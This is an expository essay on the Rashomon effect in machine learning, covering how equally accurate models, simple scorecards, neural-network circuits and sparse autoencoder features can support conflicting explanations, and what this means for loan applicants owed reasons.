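The model class should include every kind of model the organization would seriously consider using. On the FICO credit data, Rudin and colleagues measured how much four kinds of model relied on three of the features. A reliance value of 1.18 means that shuffling the feature raised the loss by 18%.

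| Model | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The additive model hardly relies on the external risk estimate and was slightly more accurate than the boosted trees, so an analyst who considered only boosted trees might wrongly conclude that the estimate is essential. These figures come from typical models of each kind, so the full range is at least as wide as the range in the table.

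If the class leaves out the true relationship, the range can miss the true importance. Fisher and colleagues tested this by fitting straight-line models to outcomes that were increasingly curved. Their intervals usually covered the true importance up to a moderate degree of curvature, where a standard bootstrap was beginning to fail. Beyond that, both methods failed, and larger samples generally made the errors worse. The drawback of their intervals was that they were typically two to four times as wide as the bootstrap's.

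A very flexible class can have the opposite problem, because its models may agree on all real cases but behave very differently on the impossible ones that shuffling creates. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, the model $(1+k)x_1-kx_2$ makes the same predictions on real data for every value of $k$. As $k$ grows, shuffling $x_1$ alone raises the loss without bound. The upper end of the range then depends only on the limit the analyst sets on the size of the weights. Something similar may have affected the COMPAS results, where the upper end of 3.61 was the highest reliance possible for any model in the class, whether or not it predicted well. When the upper end depends on such a limit, the analyst should report the limit and add the conditional range, which uses only combinations of features that can occur.

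## Does choosing a simple model solve the problem?

Describing a whole set of good models takes work, and many analysts would rather use one model simple enough to read. They need to know how much accuracy they would lose, and whether the simple model's explanation is the only one the data support.

### The Occam dilemma

Breiman expected simple models to be much less accurate. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow a vote among 100 trees. He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler is better. A single tree is easy to read. Breiman once showed a group of Colorado judges a decision tree for delays in criminal cases, in which one question was whether the case came from a certain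 district. He overheard a judge say that he had always known that district was slow.

Breiman compared the two methods on ten datasets, including these five.

| Dataset | Test error of a forest | Test error of a single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Glass types | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Printed letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |

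His advice was to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that there is generally no such dilemma on noisy tabular data. Noise tends to produce a large Rashomon set, which probably contains a simple model. The diabetes results fit her view, because both methods make many errors there and the forest is barely better. The glass results fit it less well, although that dataset has only 214 cases in six classes, so its errors may come more from a lack of data than from noise.

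Rudin also thinks Breiman tested the wrong simple models. Breiman built his trees with CART, which picks one question at a time and never searches for the best whole tree. Suppose the outcome is "yes" when exactly one of two coin tosses lands heads. Asking about either coin alone leaves both branches half "yes" and half "no", so by CART's measure, neither question improves the tree. A tree that uses both coins is always right, and a modern search over whole trees would find it.

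Linear models have a different weakness. If a linear model includes age, the predicted risk of reoffending has to change by the same amount with each year of age, but Rudin expects the risk to fall with age and then level off. A generalized additive model can represent this because it adds up a separate curve for each feature. Rudin counts such models as simple if they fit on a sheet of paper.

Hoadley, the credit-scoring analyst who commented on Breiman's paper, made a similar case in 2001. His scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Rudin considers such results the norm, though Breiman called this one an exception.

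### The argument that a simple, accurate model exists

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) give the theory behind Rudin's reply in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. They consider a complex class of models $\mathcal F_2$ that contains a simpler class $\mathcal F_1$. For example, $\mathcal F_2$ could be all linear models and $\mathcal F_1$ those with a few whole-number weights.

They first assume that at least one simple model belongs to the true Rashomon set of the complex class, even if nobody knows which one. If the classes are finite and no single loss exceeds $b$, then with probability at least $1-\alpha$

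$$
L(f_2^*)-b\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal F_1|+\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}\ \le\ \hat L(\hat f_1)\ \le\ L(f_2^*)+\epsilon+b\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{2n}}
$$

Here $L(f_2^*)$ is the expected loss of the best complex model, $\hat L(\hat f_1)$ is the training loss of the best simple model, $\epsilon$ is the tolerance and $n$ is the number of cases. If there are 10,000 cases and 100,000 simple models, the tolerance is one percentage point, and the best complex model is wrong 20% of the time, then with 95% confidence the best simple model's training error is between 17.2% and 22.2%. An analyst could therefore search only the simple class and lose little accuracy. But nobody can check the assumption directly, because it is about the whole population.

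A large Rashomon set makes the assumption plausible. If a share $r$ of the complex models is good and the simple class consists of $m$ models drawn at random from the complex class, the chance that the simple class contains no good model is about $(1-r)^m$. With 100,000 simple models, if 0.0053% of the complex models are good, that chance is about half a percent. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the random draw is artificial. Real simple models resemble each other, so they may all lie in a part of the complex class where no model is good.

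Another theorem replaces the random draw with two other assumptions. The losses of two models within a distance of $\delta$ must differ by at most $K\delta$, and every good complex model must have a simple model within a distance of $\delta$. If several non-overlapping balls of radius $\delta$ fit inside the Rashomon set, each ball contains a different accurate simple model.

The theorem depends heavily on the second assumption. If the best complex model has a simple neighbour, that neighbour's loss is at most $K\delta$ higher, however small the Rashomon set is. A close neighbour may not be very simple, though. For example, a tree needs 50 leaves to stay within 0.01 of a straight line that rises from 0 to 1. A large Rashomon set guarantees several different simple models, so an analyst who relies on this theorem to find one readable model should expect to find others that could give different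 explanations.

### What the Rashomon ratio measured

To test the theory in practice, Semenova and colleagues ran logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on 38 public datasets. On the datasets with the largest Rashomon ratios, the algorithms' accuracies were all within about five percentage points of each other, and none did much worse on new cases than in training. The algorithms also performed alike on some datasets with small ratios, so similar accuracy does not show that the ratio is large.

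Nobody can count all the models these algorithms could produce, so the team estimated the ratio for decision trees with seven levels of questions. They sampled 250,000 trees for each split of the data, gave every leaf the label that best fitted the training cases, and used a tolerance of five points. A "large" ratio was about $10^{-37}$%. Under the random-draw formula, a ratio that small would require more than $10^{39}$ simple models.

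These ratios are so small mainly because the calculation counts every possible way of labelling a tree's leaves. A tree with seven levels has 128 leaves and therefore $2^{128}$ possible labellings, nearly all of them absurd. The highest ratio the team reported, for credit card data, is $2.9387\times10^{-37}$%, which matches $1/2^{128}$ to the last digit. This suggests that every sampled tree was within the tolerance, whatever its splits. By the same calculation, about 75% of sampled trees were within the tolerance on a dataset of congressional votes and 0.03% on a dataset of banknotes.

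The link between large ratios and similar accuracy is therefore not very surprising. If most sampled trees come within five percentage points of the best model, five well-designed algorithms can be expected to do so too. Five points is also a wide margin. If 80% of borrowers repay and the best model is right 83% of the time, a tree that predicts that everyone repays is only three points worse, yet it is useless to a lender.

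The experiments still give an analyst some reason to search for a simpler model when several algorithms perform about equally well, both in training and on new cases. Rudin and colleagues write cautiously that a large Rashomon effect "correlates" with the existence of such models.

### How much accuracy do simple models lose?

Comparing models directly avoids the need for the Rashomon ratio. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which is a type of generalized additive model. It scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 and 0.8430 for two popular boosting programs and 0.8432 for a neural network. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.005 would not matter. The simple model also made predictions for 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the most accurate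 alternative took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

In other comparisons, simple models were less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes tests by Johansson and others on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque ensembles were slightly more accurate than trees and decision lists. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that its neural network for tabular data beat interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested and tied with logistic regression on another. Those tests were run by the network's developers, who present it as interpretable too.

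Much also depends on which simple model the analyst tries. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually did best at predicting quantities. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train.

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) gives the conventional view that simple models are often less accurate, particularly on complex tasks. Rudin agrees that neural networks perform far better on images and language. She attributes this to a lack of noise in the data, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair, whereas two borrowers with identical records may not both repay.

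Low noise is only part of the difficulty, because people cannot reason about pixels and sound waves as features. A patient's cancer risk over the next few years is uncertain, but a model that predicts it from a mammogram still starts with a grid of pixels. Rudin and colleagues studied a black-box model for this task and found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They replaced its opaque parts with an explicit comparison of the two sides, and the simpler model performed "nearly as well". In SPIE's *Beyond the black box* (2024), Rudin describes similar work on neural networks whose readings of brain and heart signals come with explanations. These models are easier to follow than ordinary networks, but they do not fit on a sheet of paper.

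In the August 2026 AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin accepts black boxes where mistakes matter little or where a person can correct the output, as when a program outlines organs in a scan. She says researchers cannot yet make large language models interpretable because "we don't know what interpretability means for them". She also says that simple models match complex ones "under very general conditions" when there is noise. This claim is stronger than the one in her 2024 paper with Zhong and others, which says that researchers have proved the link between noise and a large Rashomon effect "in specific cases".

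### Reading one model and choosing among many

When a simple model is accurate enough, using it removes most disagreement between explanations of the same model. A scorecard shows how many points each answer adds, so the reader doesn't need to choose between SHAP and LIME or worry about random background samples.

Some ambiguity remains if the reader sees only part of the model. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has late payments or high debt. One decision tree checks late payments first and another checks debt first, but both make the same decision for every applicant. Either tree refuses an applicant with both problems after one check, so the path shows only late payments in the first tree and only debt in the second. The applicant would have to fix both problems to avoid refusal, but a reader can see that only from the whole tree.

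Equally accurate models can still disagree even if everyone can read each model in full. Breiman's examples of the Rashomon effect included five-feature linear regressions and single decision trees, which are among the easiest models to read. He also warned that simplifying a model can make its explanation less stable. An analyst who cuts a logistic regression from 15 features to 4 is choosing among 1,365 possible sets, and slightly different data may well lead to a different set.

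Breiman's remedy was to combine many models. He cites a study of toxic chemicals in which a combination of four-feature regressions was more accurate and more stable than a single one. But the combination may use all 15 features, so it loses the advantage of a short list. Fisher and colleagues add that many different combinations may fit equally well, so the same ambiguity would arise among combinations instead of single models.

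The cardiovascular comparison shows how much equally accurate models can differ. The explainable boosting machine's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the boosted trees but only 0.83 with those of two large pretrained models, one of which performed slightly better than the explainable boosting machine. A hospital that chose the readable model would know exactly how it calculated each patient's score, but another model could have given some of those patients quite different scores.

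Rudin accepts that good models can disagree, and in the interview she recommends looking at the whole Rashomon set to learn which variables matter. She favors simple models because people can check and correct them. When she worked on New York's power grid, boosting and support vector machines predicted manhole fires and explosions no better than logistic regression. But engineers could understand the regression, and their comments helped her team find errors in the data and improve the model's accuracy.

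### Readable weights can still mislead

A linear model's weights are easy to read, but they are also easy to misunderstand when features are collinear. Suppose a lender's model predicts risk as debt minus half the number of credit cards, with both features standardized and a correlation of 0.9 between them. People with more cards are riskier on average because they also tend to have more debt, but a reader could conclude the opposite from the negative weight on cards. If the model is correct, someone whose number of cards is one standard deviation above average has an expected risk score 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 above average.

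Both statements are true, but they involve different comparisons. The weight applies to a comparison between people with the same debt, who usually have similar numbers of cards when the correlation is 0.9. A reader who doesn't know this may take the weight as advice to open more accounts.

Breiman describes a real case in which people read too much into one weight. A university statistician regressed staff salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The weight for gender was statistically significant, and people accepted this as strong evidence of sex discrimination. Breiman objected that nobody had asked whether the data could show if there was discrimination. He wrote that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism rather than nature's.

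Rudin agrees that a readable model need not describe causes. Past crimes, for example, help predict future crimes but, in her view, do not cause them. To study causes, she prefers methods that do not depend on any single model, such as comparing people who are nearly identical except for one feature.

### Which kind of simplicity?

Analysts who agree to use a simple model may still disagree about what counts as simple. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, argues that people understand linear models and trees in different ways. Someone who knows how a linear model responds to a change in an input for one case knows how it responds for every case. A tree can behave differently for different groups of cases, so the reader has to see how it divides them up.

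Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to understand: more input features, a larger model, curved effects and more complicated interactions. Reducing one may require increasing another. A generalized additive model allows curves of almost any shape but rules out interactions, while a small tree can contain interactions among several features and still be easy to read.

Some methods include this trade-off in a formula. Multivariate adaptive regression splines combine straight-line segments and their products, and choose the final model using a criterion that penalizes both extra features and extra breaks between segments. Räz finds no theoretical reason for any particular balance between the two penalties. The balance affects which features the model uses, so two analysts with the same data may get different explanations because they prefer different kinds of simplicity. Ruling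 out interactions can also change the explanation, as in the earlier example where $x_1^2$ could stand in for $x_1x_2$.

An analyst can explain precisely why a given tree or additive model is understandable without ranking all models on a single scale, so Räz does not conclude that interpretability is meaningless. Similarly, mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods, and each proof can still be held to clear standards.

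### Selecting a good model by added constraints

When many models are equally accurate, users can choose among them on other grounds. Rudin and colleagues have built interactive tools that present all the good decision trees for a dataset and let users filter them. A lender might require a model to be monotonic in late payments, meaning that an extra late payment can never lower the predicted risk. Others might filter by fairness or company policy. Users can check many such rules by reading a simple model, whereas a black box may break them in cases that nobody has tested.

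A constraint can exclude unreasonable explanations and still leave more than one. In the example where the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ plus noise, the correlation is 0.99 and the tolerance is 0.05, the weight of $x_1$ can lie anywhere between −0.59 and 2.59. If the analyst knows that neither feature can lower the outcome and excludes negative weights, the range shrinks to between 0 and 2.16. The models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ both remain, so the constraint does not determine which feature matters.

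Constraining one feature can also change the explanation for another. In the credit card example, suppose the lender requires that having more cards never lower the predicted risk. The most accurate model that meets this requirement gives cards a weight of zero, and the weight of debt falls from 1 to 0.55. If the noise has a variance of 1, the expected squared error rises only from 1 to 1.0475. The new model is nearly as accurate and may be easier to defend, but a given amount of debt now adds just over half as much to the predicted risk.

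A constraint sometimes reduces accuracy more than the analyst expected. In the pneumonia data from the first section, patients with asthma died less often. A hospital has good reason to forbid a model from treating asthma as protective, but the constrained model may fit the old records less well. If its loss exceeds the tolerance, it is no longer one of the equally accurate models, and a hospital that chooses it is giving up some measured accuracy for safety.

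*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) quotes Davis, Anderson and Walls, who define the Rashomon effect partly by a lack of evidence favoring one account over the others. Some constraints supply such evidence. If an experiment has shown that a drug raises blood pressure, a doctor has a factual reason to reject a model that assumes the opposite. A company's preference for a short scorecard may be a sensible reason to use one, but it is not evidence that the features on the scorecard matter more than those it leaves out.

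Causal knowledge can narrow the explanations more than a monotonicity rule can. If the analyst in the two-feature example knows that $x_2$ is only a consequence of $x_1$ and drops $x_2$, every remaining good model gives $x_1$ a weight between 1.82 and 2.16. But an analyst who had the causes backwards and kept only $x_2$ would get exactly the same range of weights and the same accuracy. Only an experiment, or data from a setting where the two features are less closely linked, could reveal the mistake.

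## Do the internals of neural networks also have several explanations?

An analyst who attributes a prediction to a model's inputs sees only those inputs and the output. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can also record every intermediate value, change it and rerun the calculation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to work out what algorithm a network has learned. That algorithm might be the single true explanation of the network, even when attributions to its inputs conflict.

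### How networks mix concepts together

A neural network passes its input through layers of neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. The simplest way to interpret a network, working out what each neuron stands for, often fails because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. This is called polysemanticity. A likely cause is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

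A layer with two neurons can store three concepts, such as cats, cars and contracts, by giving each a direction 120 degrees from the other two. To read a concept, later layers multiply each neuron's activation by the matching number in that concept's direction and add the results.

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading for cats | Reading for cars | Reading for contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
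| Cats | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cars | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Contracts | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Cats and cars | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later layers discard negative readings, they recover a concept perfectly when it occurs alone. When two concepts occur together, each appears at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only if the concepts seldom occur together. Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so no single label describes it.

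The overlap also makes activations ambiguous. Cats and cars together produce (0.5, 0.87), but so would a single fourth concept whose direction lay halfway between theirs. To choose between these interpretations, an analyst has to look at many activations and make an assumption, usually that only a few concepts are active at once.

### Many circuits in one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could search every circuit. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if only the first is true. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

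The team trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR perfectly, then searched for explanations in two ways. One search began with circuits, which are parts of the network that still give every correct answer after the researchers remove the rest. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, whose values matched the activations of its neurons. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

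The other search began with an algorithm and looked for neurons that store its intermediate values. To test a candidate, the researchers swapped in activations from a different input. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0, and the researchers replace the activations that supposedly store "at least one" with those from the inputs 0 and 0. The algorithm's output changes from 1 to 0, so the network's output should change too. The researchers tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of locating them in the network that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm.

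The circuit count somewhat exaggerates the variety. The whole network, for example, is a perfect circuit that contains all the others. But double counting alone doesn't explain how two different algorithms can both succeed in the same network.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

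Large language models might have fewer explanations relative to their size, because they are trained to do much more. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, but with no noticeable further drop beyond four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. Adding all the earlier layers to any of these gives a circuit for the entire network. Telling zeros from ones is still a tiny task compared with writing text. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

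### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It cites studies in which several kinds of methods, including sparse autoencoders and tests that change activations, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It adds an example with BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomized. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from a network's activations, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The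 network had learned nothing about sentiment, but random layers scramble the information about a review's words without erasing it, so the probe could still learn from it.

The remedy is to compare the trained network with random networks of the same design as well as with guessing. If the analyst tests $B$ random networks and $m$ of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

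$$
\hat p=\frac{1+m}{1+B}
$$

With 100 random networks, of which four match the trained one, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05. The paper applies this test to three probes, with these results:

| What the probe predicts | Trained network | Result against 100 randomized networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | No layer is significantly better, although all beat guessing |
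| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | The final layers are significantly better |

Even in the third case, a probe of the model's initial word representations, before any other layer had processed them, already explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and much better by the end. On sentiment, BERT's later layers did outperform the random networks, though the difference was not statistically significant, so the result does not prove that BERT ignores sentiment.

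More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. They would then report their uncertainty, and if several explanations fit equally well, they would report all of them. This is much like reporting a Rashomon set, with explanations in place of models.

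Comparison with random networks is the easy part of this proposal, and the paper calls it a low bar. It can reveal a finding that any network would have produced, but it does not help researchers choose between two circuits that both reproduce a trained network's behaviour perfectly.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same concepts twice?

Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to undo superposition. An autoencoder learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation pattern as a sum of just a few of them. In the example of cats, cars and contracts, it should recover the three directions. Researchers often call the learned directions "features", although they are not inputs to the model. Many hope that each one corresponds to a concept the network uses.

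If a network's internals have only one explanation, two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network should find the same list of directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on identical data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the directions one to one by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A direction counted as shared if the part of the autoencoder that detects it and the part that writes it back both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees.

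Even so, autoencoders for the language model Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 directions, shared only 30% of their directions. Smaller autoencoders for the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine of these smaller autoencoders, about 35% of the directions in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some of the unshared directions were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words. An analyst who trained only the second autoencoder might not have learned that the network represents such citations.

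The amount of overlap depends heavily on the autoencoder's design and training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of directions were shared, but they used shorter lists of directions and an older type of autoencoder, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of directions were stable across seeds when the autoencoder was set to let 64 be active at once. The share was 56% at 128 and close to zero at 256.

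Autoencoders that reconstruct a model's activity well can still find different concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After training on 5 million tokens, an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B preserved the model's behaviour nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its directions closely matched the reference's. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. Similarly, the predictions of equally accurate credit models agreed much better than their explanations.

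Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their tests, the stable directions carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and to predict text. Each unstable direction had little effect by itself and usually responded to a rare surface pattern in the text. But groups of unstable directions spanned subspaces that reappeared from one seed to the next.

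Suppose, for example, that one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses

$$
\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2)
$$

The directions in each set are perpendicular to each other, and both sets span the same space. But no direction in one set has a similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so by the 0.7 rule the two autoencoders share no directions. A claim that the network stores something in this space would hold for both seeds, but a claim about what a single direction means might not.

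Researchers may be able to identify the unstable directions without training many autoencoders. In *Neighbor Crowding*, a score based on six statistics from a single run ranked a stable direction above an unstable one about 87% of the time, compared with 61% when directions were ranked by how often they were active. Researchers could use such a score to decide which concepts to report with more caution.

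### What separately trained networks have in common

Different autoencoders for one network describe the same activations differently. Separately trained networks could differ in the activations themselves, but there is some evidence that they converge. Ghosh and colleagues cite Lan and others, who found that autoencoder directions cover similar spaces even in different language models. In *PhysSAE* (2026), autoencoders for networks that solve equations from physics learned very different directions from one seed to the next, with an average similarity of about 0.35. However, separately trained networks scored similarly on a measure of how localized the causal effects were.

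Convergence at this level would help researchers judge whether a finding about one network is likely to apply to another. It would not mean that the networks share one explanation, because two networks can store information in similar spaces and still use it differently. The convergence may also result from how networks are usually trained rather than from what accuracy requires, since Feng and colleagues trained accurate image classifiers to use very different concepts.

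### What interventions can rule out

Researchers can change a network's intermediate values as well as observe them, and *The Dead Salmons* gives an example in which doing so leaves only one explanation. A network copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only $A$, only $B$, or both always gives the right answer. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$.

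Suppose a researcher sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0. The network outputs 1, but the circuit with only $B$ predicts 0, so the researcher can reject that circuit. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit with only $A$ in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both neurons.

The conclusion depends on the choice of intervention. If the researcher had switched off one neuron at a time, the others would have compensated and the output would never have changed, so each neuron would have looked useless. In larger networks, researchers call this kind of compensation the hydra effect.

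Interventions can also distinguish the formulas $x_1$, $x_2$ and $(x_1+x_2)/2$ from the earlier example, in which $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$. If an analyst enters 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, the formulas give 1, 0 and ½, so the output shows which one a model has learned.

If some explanation answers every question correctly, asking more questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, but more than one may remain. The swapping test that Méloux and colleagues used is also an intervention, and 159 candidates passed it. The example with $A$ and $B$ is also easy because it has only four possible circuits and the researcher knows where the two paths are. In a large network, a backup path may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal it.

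### A language model with a fixed list of concepts

Developers can also choose the concepts before training instead of searching for them afterwards. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters developed by Guide Labs. The team compiled more than 33,000 concepts and used them to label over a trillion tokens of text. During training, the model learned to predict both the text and these labels.

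Just before Steerling chooses a token, it splits its hidden state $h$, the list of activations from its last layer, into three parts:

$$
h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon
$$

Here $\hat k$ is a sum of the directions of the named concepts, each multiplied by how active the concept is. $\hat u$ is a similar sum over a larger set of unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of every possible token is exactly the sum of contributions from these three parts. For example, if the token "ballot" has a score of 6, named concepts such as elections might contribute 3, unnamed concepts 2 and the remainder 1.

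Madsen and colleagues present this design as a response to the Rashomon effect. Retraining would change the model's weights, but not the list of named concepts, the rule for computing their contributions, or the meaning of a missing word. Steerling learns by filling in masked tokens, so an analyst can mask a word without giving the model a kind of input it has never seen. This avoids the impossible cases that shuffling and SHAP can create.

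To measure how the design affects performance, the team trained smaller models with and without the concepts over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the concepts shift the curve of performance against computing power by a small, fixed amount, and that the penalty does not grow. The size of the shift is uncertain because the concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters in models of around 10 million parameters, but only about 4% in Steerling. On standard benchmarks, Steerling came within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap does not isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in their training data and methods.

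Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the parts of a score would add up exactly even if every concept were labelled wrongly. Madsen and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the score comes from concepts. The figure was 85% after the main training and 89% after the final stage, but it includes unnamed concepts. A model could reach 90% with 10% from named concepts and 80% from unnamed ones. As a check on the names, a language model rated how well each named concept's direction matched its description, and the average was about 3.8 out of 5.

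The unnamed concepts have no labels to keep them the same between runs, so they may vary, like the directions of sparse autoencoders. The contributions of the named concepts can also vary, as the explanations of Brunet and colleagues' credit models did even though those models used the same features.

Correlated concepts could cause the same problem here as correlated features. Suppose that "elections" and "politics" are always active together and to the same degree. The score of "ballot" then depends only on the sum of their contributions, which might be 3 and 0 in one training run and 1.5 and 1.5 in another. Steerling's training penalizes overlap between named and unnamed concepts, but this penalty does not apply between two named concepts. Real concepts rarely coincide so completely, so the training text will limit the possible splits somewhat. Developers could find out how much the split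 still varies by training the model several times and comparing the contributions for the same text.

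## What does this mean for people who are owed reasons?

A bank that refuses a loan often has to tell the applicant why, and the applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. Suppose the bank can choose between the equally accurate models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ from the two-feature example, where $x_1$ is now late payments and $x_2$ is debt. The two features again have a correlation of 0.99, and the bank refuses anyone whose score is above 1.5.

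Ana has a value of 1.0 for late payments and 0.9 for debt. The model that uses late payments gives her a score of 2.0 and the model that uses debt gives her 1.8, so both refuse her, but for different reasons. If both her values were 0.2 lower, her scores would be 1.6 and 1.4, and only the model that uses late payments would refuse her. The choice of model would then decide whether she gets the loan, not just which reason she is given.

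Conflicting reasons are much more common here than conflicting decisions. If the features are normally distributed, about 21% of applicants get refusals from both models, always for different reasons, while only 3.4% get different decisions. The credit models that Brunet and colleagues trained showed a similar imbalance.

*The Attribution Impossibility* describes a credit model in which retraining with a new random seed could change whether a refusal notice gives income or debt-to-income ratio as the reason. The preprint calls the notice a coin flip, but its test on LendingClub records found no such instability.

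### When another model would have said yes

Equally accurate models that give the same person different predictions show what Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, call predictive multiplicity. They introduced two measures of it. Let $h_0$ be the model an organization would normally use, and let $S_\epsilon$ be the Rashomon set, with the tolerance $\epsilon$ measured from the error rate of $h_0$. For $n$ people,

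$$
\text{ambiguity}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]
$$

$$
\text{discrepancy}=\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]
$$

Ambiguity is the share of people about whom at least one competing model disagrees with $h_0$. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the organization switched to a single competitor. Suppose a lender has ten applicants and two competing models. One disagrees with the lender's model about two applicants, and the other disagrees about three different ones. Five applicants could have received another decision, so ambiguity is 50%. Switching to a single competitor would change at most three decisions, so discrepancy is 30%.

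Marx and colleagues calculated both measures for linear models on eight sets of American criminal justice records, with outcomes such as rearrest and failure to appear in court. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. On the COMPAS data for rearrest, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The competing model that changed the most predictions also had a different explanation, giving a misdemeanour charge a weight of −7.5, compared with −0.2 in the baseline model.

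These are worst-case figures, and a replacement chosen at random would probably change fewer predictions. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different penalties instead of searching the whole class, they found an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. An organization can therefore detect multiplicity by trying a range of ordinary models, but it cannot rule multiplicity out that way.

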